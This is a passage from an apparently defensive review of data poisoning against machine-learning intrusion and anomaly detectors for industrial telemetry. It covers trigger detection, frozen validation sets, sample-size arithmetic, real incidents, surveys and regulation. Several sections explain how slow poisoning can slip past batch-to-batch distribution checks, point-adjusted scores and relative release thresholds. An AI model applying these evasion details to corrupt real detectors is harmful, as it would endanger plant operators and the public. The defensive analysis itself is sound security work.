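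PDB came closer to TimeGuard on the other datasets. Against BackTime on the weather data, PDB raised the distance from 15.9 to 56.4, compared with 66.5 for TimeGuard. On the ETTm1 transformer data, the two were almost equal, at 1.42 and 1.44. PDB increased the error on clean inputs by 9% and 14% on these datasets. Trusted data can therefore help with time series, but Nguyen and colleagues note that they are costly to obtain.

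Trusted data can also provide a clean model for comparison. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted triggers in a neural network that classifies traffic flows, each summarised by more than 80 features. Some triggers worked with as little as 0.001% of the training data poisoned, and scores on clean test data stayed close to normal. Timing features made the most effective triggers.

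To find a trigger, they changed one feature at a time and looked for the smallest change that made the model classify most attacks as harmless. This search alone was misleading because clean models are also sensitive to some features, and in one test the poisoned feature ranked 21st. They then ran the same search on a second model, trained on a small trusted subset to reproduce normal behaviour, and ranked the features by the difference between the two models.

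With this comparison, a trigger in the flow's duration ranked first, scoring 1.07 against 0.67 for the next feature. In a second ranking, the poisoned feature was the total time between return packets, which came second with 0.889, behind an unpoisoned feature with 0.914. The paper calls the separation unambiguous, which the second result doesn't support, but either ranking would give an engineer a short list of features to investigate. The method still has to be tested on raw time series, where a trigger can be a shape spread over many readings.

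### A release check on honest data

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, tested whether a check improves the choice between a deployed intrusion detector and its retrained replacement. They used three public network traffic datasets, which contained drift but no poisoning, and compared the two detectors on a small labelled sample before choosing one.

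Held-out validation helped when the replacement detector had a disadvantage, such as less training data or feature scaling inherited from the old detector. When both detectors had their own preprocessing and similar amounts of data, it gave no benefit on average. In each of 13 replays of real traffic in time order, always installing the new detector did at least as well as keeping the original.

An operator therefore shouldn't expect a release check to raise everyday performance. Its value against poisoning lies in rare cases that this study didn't include. The results also suggest that a check may fail without poisoning, because the last refit used too little data. Increasing the replacement's training data from 512 to 2,000 examples per class improved the result of installing it by 0.38 to 1.67 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on attacks and on harmless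 traffic).

### How many cases a check needs

Suppose poisoning changes the detector's verdict on a share q of cases. The chance that n independent cases include at least one changed verdict is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, the check needs 299 cases if q is 1%, and 2,995 if q is 0.1%.

A row of telemetry is rarely an independent case. Windows of 30 readings that start one second apart share 29 of their readings. SWaT's 54,621 attack rows come from only 36 attacks, an average of about 1,500 rows each. If each attack counts as one case and poisoning changes the verdict on 1% of attacks, SWaT has only a 30% chance of including an affected attack. For a 95% chance, poisoning would have to change the verdict on about 8% of attacks. Normal data have the same problem. If only one case per day is independent, collecting 299 independent cases takes almost ten months.

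A single changed verdict also doesn't prove poisoning, because every refit changes some verdicts. If ordinary retraining changes 1% of verdicts and poisoning changes another 1%, the check needs roughly 1,600 independent cases to keep its rates of false alarms and missed poisoning both at about 5%. Detecting large damage needs far fewer cases. For the invented sensor, about 40 independent readings from faults averaging 107 would distinguish a miss rate of 31% from one of 57% with the same reliability.

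These calculations assume that the frozen set is a random sample of the cases the detector will face, but an attacker chooses which case to present. If the planned attack resembles nothing in the set, testing on thousands of other attacks may not reveal the damage from poisoning.

### Small losses that add up

Many operators would compare each new detector with the one it replaces and allow a small loss, because scores vary a little between refits. If they allow a relative loss of 1% per release, the detection rate can fall to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its original value after 20 releases. A detector that once caught 80% of attacks would then catch about 65%, even though every release passed. With weekly refits, this takes less than five months.

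Comparison with a fixed baseline prevents this. If the detection rate must not fall more than 3% below the original detector's, three successive losses of 1% pass and the fourth fails. The fixed baseline also makes the loss easier to measure. On 36 attacks, a 1% loss is about a third of an attack, which is too small to show up in a single check, while an 18% loss is six or seven attacks.

### Scores that hide damage

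Point adjustment, introduced in the first section, counts a whole attack as found if the detector raises one correct alarm during it. A detector that raises alarms at random on one reading in 500 would be credited with finding about 95% of attacks lasting 1,500 readings.

This convention can hide poisoning, as the invented sensor shows. Slow poisoning at 5% eventually raises the detector's limit to about 108.5, and it then misses 77% of readings from a fault averaging 107. If the fault lasts 1,500 readings and they vary independently, at least one will almost certainly exceed the limit, so the point-adjusted score is 100% both before and after the poisoning.

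Many detectors raise an alarm only after several high readings in a row. Suppose this one needs ten. Before the poisoning, each reading during the fault has a 69% chance of exceeding the limit, and a run of ten at some point is almost certain. Afterwards, the chance per reading falls to 23%, and the chance of such a run at any point in the fault is about one in 2,000. Scoring the detector with the plant's own alarm rule would show that it now almost never raises an alarm for this fault.

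Counting detected events can also hide delays in detection. If a tank overflows ten minutes into an attack, an alarm after 20 minutes is too late to be useful, but it counts the same as an alarm after one minute. A release check should therefore record the time to the first alarm.

An operator who looks only at the miss rate over all rows could mistake a hidden attack for ordinary variation. Completely hiding one average SWaT attack raises that rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. When Ozbek and colleagues trained detectors on clean data with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the miss rate was 3.1 points for the local outlier factor and 5.6 points for the minimum covariance determinant. Listing the results for each attack separately would expose the hidden one.

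### When the frozen set gets old

A frozen validation set contains only old readings, so it can block a valid update after a genuine change in the plant. Suppose the invented sensor's normal average falls from 100 to 96, and the operator correctly retrains the detector with a limit of 102. The new detector raises false alarms on 16% of the old normal readings, so the check blocks it.

If the average instead rises to 104, the correct limit is 110. The new detector then misses 93% of the old faults averaging 107, which looks like severe poisoning. Someone has to distinguish a real change in the plant from poisoning, for example by checking the sensor against an independent gauge. Blocking the update without this check keeps the old detector in service, and it raises false alarms on 16% of the new normal readings.

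Refreshing the validation set gives the attacker another opportunity, because if the operator fills it with recent readings that raised no alarm, slow poison can enter the training and validation data together. Adding a new, dated section and keeping the old ones is safer than replacing the whole set, because a sudden disagreement between sections then shows that something has changed. The new section also needs its own evidence, such as manual measurements or faults that engineers deliberately introduced.

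Keeping the refresh date secret probably adds little protection against a patient attacker. Kravchik and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule can estimate the longest interval between retrainings and space out the poison accordingly. Someone who falsifies a sensor continuously doesn't need to know the refresh date or the retraining schedule. A waiting period before new data enter the frozen set helps only if somebody discovers the tampering during that period.

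### What repeated use gives away

Even an uncorrupted validation set becomes less reliable when engineers use it to choose between many detectors. Suppose 20 candidates would each catch 80% of attacks in the long run, and their results on 36 test attacks vary independently. The highest-scoring one will appear to catch a little over 90% by chance. If the engineers release it, that inflated score can hide a real loss of several percentage points.

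Ozbek and colleagues avoided this by comparing their many neural-network configurations on validation data and using the test data only after choosing the final ones. An operator can do the same by tuning detectors on one labelled set and keeping another for the release decision.

An intruder who can see whether each retrained detector goes into service can try different falsifications of the training data and learn which ones the validation check misses. Generating new simulated attacks for every check makes this harder, but the operator then has to run the original detector on the same attacks to keep the comparison with a fixed baseline valid.

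## Reports from deployed systems, surveys of practitioners and official rules

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from its users, who can mark messages as spam or "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports that advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead the filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

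The account comes from inside Google, which runs the filter, so there is little reason to doubt that the attempts took place. But Bursztein doesn't say how Google noticed them or whether any changed which messages the filter let through.

He recommends three precautions but doesn't report how well they worked. Engineers should limit how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. They should compare each new model with the old one, for example by running both on the same live traffic. They should also keep a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that every new model must classify accurately before launch.

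Capping each source's share of the data suits Gmail, where millions of independent users can outweigh a few attackers, but a plant with one level sensor per tank can't cap that sensor's share of the readings. Comparing two models on live traffic also works better for spam, because examples of the spam an attacker wants to get through are already arriving, whereas a plant's live data probably won't contain the planned attack until it happens.

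### Manipulated malware samples

A second case comes from VirusTotal, a service where users and security companies share suspicious files. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in samples of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many of them within a short time, and all had the same compile time, which is when a program's source code was turned into an executable file. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to make the variants from one original file.

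*added VirusTotal case-study* is an entry credited to McAfee's Christiaan Beek in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. It reports that several security vendors began to label variants of a ransomware program as part of its family, even though most of the variants wouldn't run. The entry describes this as poisoning of the data that models use to recognise the family.

There is little evidence for that last step. Wrong labels on broken files don't prove that anyone trained a model on them, or that a model then missed real ransomware. Vendors also label files with hand-written rules. AVID credits the same McAfee team, so its entry isn't independent confirmation.

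How the researchers noticed the files is more useful to a defender. Each variant looked enough like ransomware to get the label, but the researchers spotted the group because the files were uploaded in a burst and shared a compile time. Both are facts about where the files came from, which is the kind of information lineage records preserve.

### No confirmed case with telemetry

No confirmed public case appears to involve an anomaly detector trained on telemetry. Gmail's filter and the malware models sort items into known classes. Trend Micro, a security vendor, submitted a case to a MITRE catalogue that it describes as based on a real poisoning attack. The target was a model hosted in a cloud container, which doesn't establish that it was a telemetry detector.

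Bursztein does describe a working detector of that kind. In 2017, people used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers. The detector caught the mining because it sharply changed the machines' resource use over time. He mentions no attempt to poison the detector.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that plants are safe. Successful slow poisoning raises no alarm, and an operator who did find it would have little reason to publish. But such attacks may also be rare. A spammer can easily send false reports and profit within days, while someone poisoning a plant's detector must control a sensor, understand the process and wait months.

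### Faults in production pipelines

Accidental damage to training data is easier to document, because nobody is trying to hide it. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports one such case, described by a practitioner. A single malware family had become far too common in a model's training data and "warped the model into performing worse than the last one". It looked like poisoning and affected deployment, but the cause was a badly configured filter. It is unclear from the account whether the team found the fault by comparing the new model with its predecessor.

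*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that hundreds of Google teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. Its main tool is a schema, a written list of requirements for each column, such as its data type, its permitted values and how often values may be missing. The system compares every new batch with the schema and alerts an engineer when something doesn't match.

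They illustrate the danger with a fault much like poisoning. A programmer reorganises some code, and a bug sets one feature to −1 for part of the live data. The model keeps making predictions, but they are less accurate. The pipeline logs live data and trains the next model on it, so the false values enter the training set. A schema that permits only positive values would catch the bug on the first day.

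In one case, the Google Play team learned from the system that a few features were always present in the training data but always missing from the live logs. Correcting the mismatch raised the app installation rate from the store's main page by 2%. This is good evidence that simple checks find harmful mistakes, at least when a mistake affects a whole column.

Detecting subtle changes requires comparing distributions. The system can measure the largest change in any one value's share of the data between two batches, and a team might set the limit at one percentage point. How well this works against slow poisoning depends heavily on which batches the team compares.

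The invented sensor shows why. About 0.2% of its healthy readings fall within half a unit of 106, the alarm limit. If an attacker makes 5% of a batch exactly 106, that share jumps to 5.2%, and the check raises an alert. If the attacker instead raises the share of false readings by half a percentage point with each batch, the tenth batch contains the same 5%, but no two consecutive batches differ by more than half a point. A check against the previous batch therefore never raises an alert, while a check against the original clean batch raises one at the third batch.

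The fixed comparison also flags harmless drift. If the sensor's true average rises from 100 to 100.2, the share of readings in some one-unit intervals changes by more than a percentage point, which is enough to trigger the alert. The engineer then has to decide whether to accept the new distribution as normal, and after accepting a dozen harmless changes may well accept the poisoned one too.

A schema helps even less here. It might allow this sensor any value from 0 to 200, so a reading of 106 would always pass.

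### What practitioners fear

Surveys could in principle reveal attacks that never reach the public. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, speaking in each to the developer who built the models and the person responsible for security. They asked which attack on machine learning would affect the organisation most. Poisoning got 10 votes, more than any other attack, and model stealing came second with 6. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.)

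These answers reflect what respondents feared and don't count incidents. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some of the concern may come from the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. Ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity companies, and the study excluded accidental failures.

Despite their worries, only 3 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they secured their machine-learning systems. The paper's summary reports that 25 of 28 lacked suitable tools, but its detailed results give 22 of 25.

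Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 people for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while experience in machine learning made no clear difference. With so few people and six statistical tests, the pattern could easily be chance.

### How many have met poisoning

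In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. But many of them described data breaches, botnets or stolen computing power. Only five described attacks on machine learning itself, and two of those were poisoning.

One of the two accounts was vague. In the other, the respondent described employees of a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. This could plausibly corrupt a detector, but the respondent didn't say what the model was for.

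The researchers recruited the 139 respondents through personal contacts and online communities, so they weren't a random sample. Even in a random sample of that size, two cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Only 14.4% of the respondents, or about 20 people, used unsupervised learning, the category that includes most detectors trained on normal data alone, so the survey provides almost no evidence about those detectors.

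A much larger survey produced a far higher figure. IO, which sells a compliance platform, reported in 2025 that 26% of organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey of 3,001 security managers in Britain and the United States, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025).

Growth in attacks alone can't explain the gap between 1.4% and 26%. IO counted any organisation whose security manager answered yes, whereas Grosse and colleagues read descriptions of the incidents and discarded most of them. Without that step, their figure would have been 17.3%. IO also sells products to worried companies. Its figure is best read as the share of security managers who believe that poisoning has happened to their organisations.

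Such beliefs can be wrong in both directions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies have suffered poisoning and one in ten of those noticed, while 3% of the other 950 wrongly blame an attacker for a data fault. The survey would then record about 34 victims, of whom only 5 are real, and miss the other 45 real victims. Better-worded questions wouldn't solve this, because the companies themselves don't know whether they were poisoned. Grosse and colleagues found that their respondents' answers often left it unclear whether an incident was an attack or an ordinary failure.

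None of these surveys appears to have measured how many operators track lineage or keep a frozen validation set. Companies would find it easier to say honestly whether they do these things than whether an attack has taken place, because they can check their own records.

### Who can reach the training data

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about access to their systems between April and July 2023. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, and the data were public in 6.6%.

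The researchers conclude that academic work overestimates what attackers can do. Most of the poisoning papers they considered, largely on images, assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Few respondents' projects fit that assumption, since they tended to use either no public data or a great deal of it.

That criticism applies only partly to telemetry. In some experiments, 1% contamination badly damaged detectors, although others needed several times as much poison as clean data. The question about access also does not cover attacks at the sensor. An operator can truthfully answer that no outsider can open the training archive, even if an intruder in the pump house controls what data goes into it.

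At least 42% of respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders had still taken some of it from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% started from a model that somebody else had trained. A plant that buys a pretrained detector also relies on a model trained by someone else, and it can't learn anything about the supplier's data from its own sensor records.

### The 2025 data security guidance

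The most relevant official advice is the *AI Data Security* sheet by the NSA and partners including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA addressed the sheet to owners of critical infrastructure, among others.

To track lineage, the agencies recommend the signed ledger described earlier. They also want whoever changes the data to sign the change, and the database to store the changed version as a new entry. They advise operators to verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if that check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database.

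Their advice on testing is less specific. They call for verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and for training, development and evaluation sets that don't overlap. They don't ask operators to keep an evaluation set fixed over time or to include labelled faults in it. A plant could therefore follow the advice by testing only on last week's healthy readings, which wouldn't reveal missed attacks.

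The sheet's evidence comes mainly from large collections of web data. Some of these collections are lists of links to images, and anyone who buys an expired web domain can replace the images stored there. The NSA and its partners cite research from 2023 in which an attacker could often control enough images for an effective attack for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. An attacker who edits Wikipedia just before it publishes a snapshot could poison up to 6.5% of the snapshot.

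Hashes work well against changed images on expired domains, because the curator saw the original image and can record its hash, but they don't help against a tampered sensor. The web research shows that poisoning can be cheap, but it doesn't test data lineage on telemetry.

The agencies tell operators that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This advice could do harm in a plant, because slow poisoning can pass for drift. In the invented sensor's case, each round raises the alarm limit by less than the one before, which looks like a process settling down.

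The rule also fails for accidents, so the speed of a change is a poor guide to its cause. The agencies' first example of drift is a data pipeline that switches from miles to kilometres. This change is abrupt, but it involves no attacker and no change in the monitored system. An operator who treats it as drift and retrains on current data, as the sheet advises for drift in general, will teach the detector the wrong scale.

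### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is a non-binding reference work. To reduce the risk of targeted poisoning, it suggests access controls, checks on the data, and records of provenance and integrity. It doesn't present a trial of provenance records on industrial detectors.

Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, developers of systems classed as high-risk must manage their training, validation and test data properly. This covers the origin of the data and preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, so developers need at least basic lineage. The data must also be as free of errors as possible. The article doesn't require hashes, signatures or a fixed validation set.

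Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, explicitly mentions poisoning. Where appropriate, a high-risk system must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate its training data. Developers of systems that keep learning in service must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement seems to cover a detector that selects the training data for its next version. The Act cites no experiments and leaves the choice of measures largely to technical standards and the developer.

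These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028.

Many of the detectors in the experiments may not fall under these articles. The Act's introductory text lists water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, but excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A model that warns of dangerous pressure in a water main could therefore be high-risk, while one that only detects intruders from the same telemetry probably isn't.
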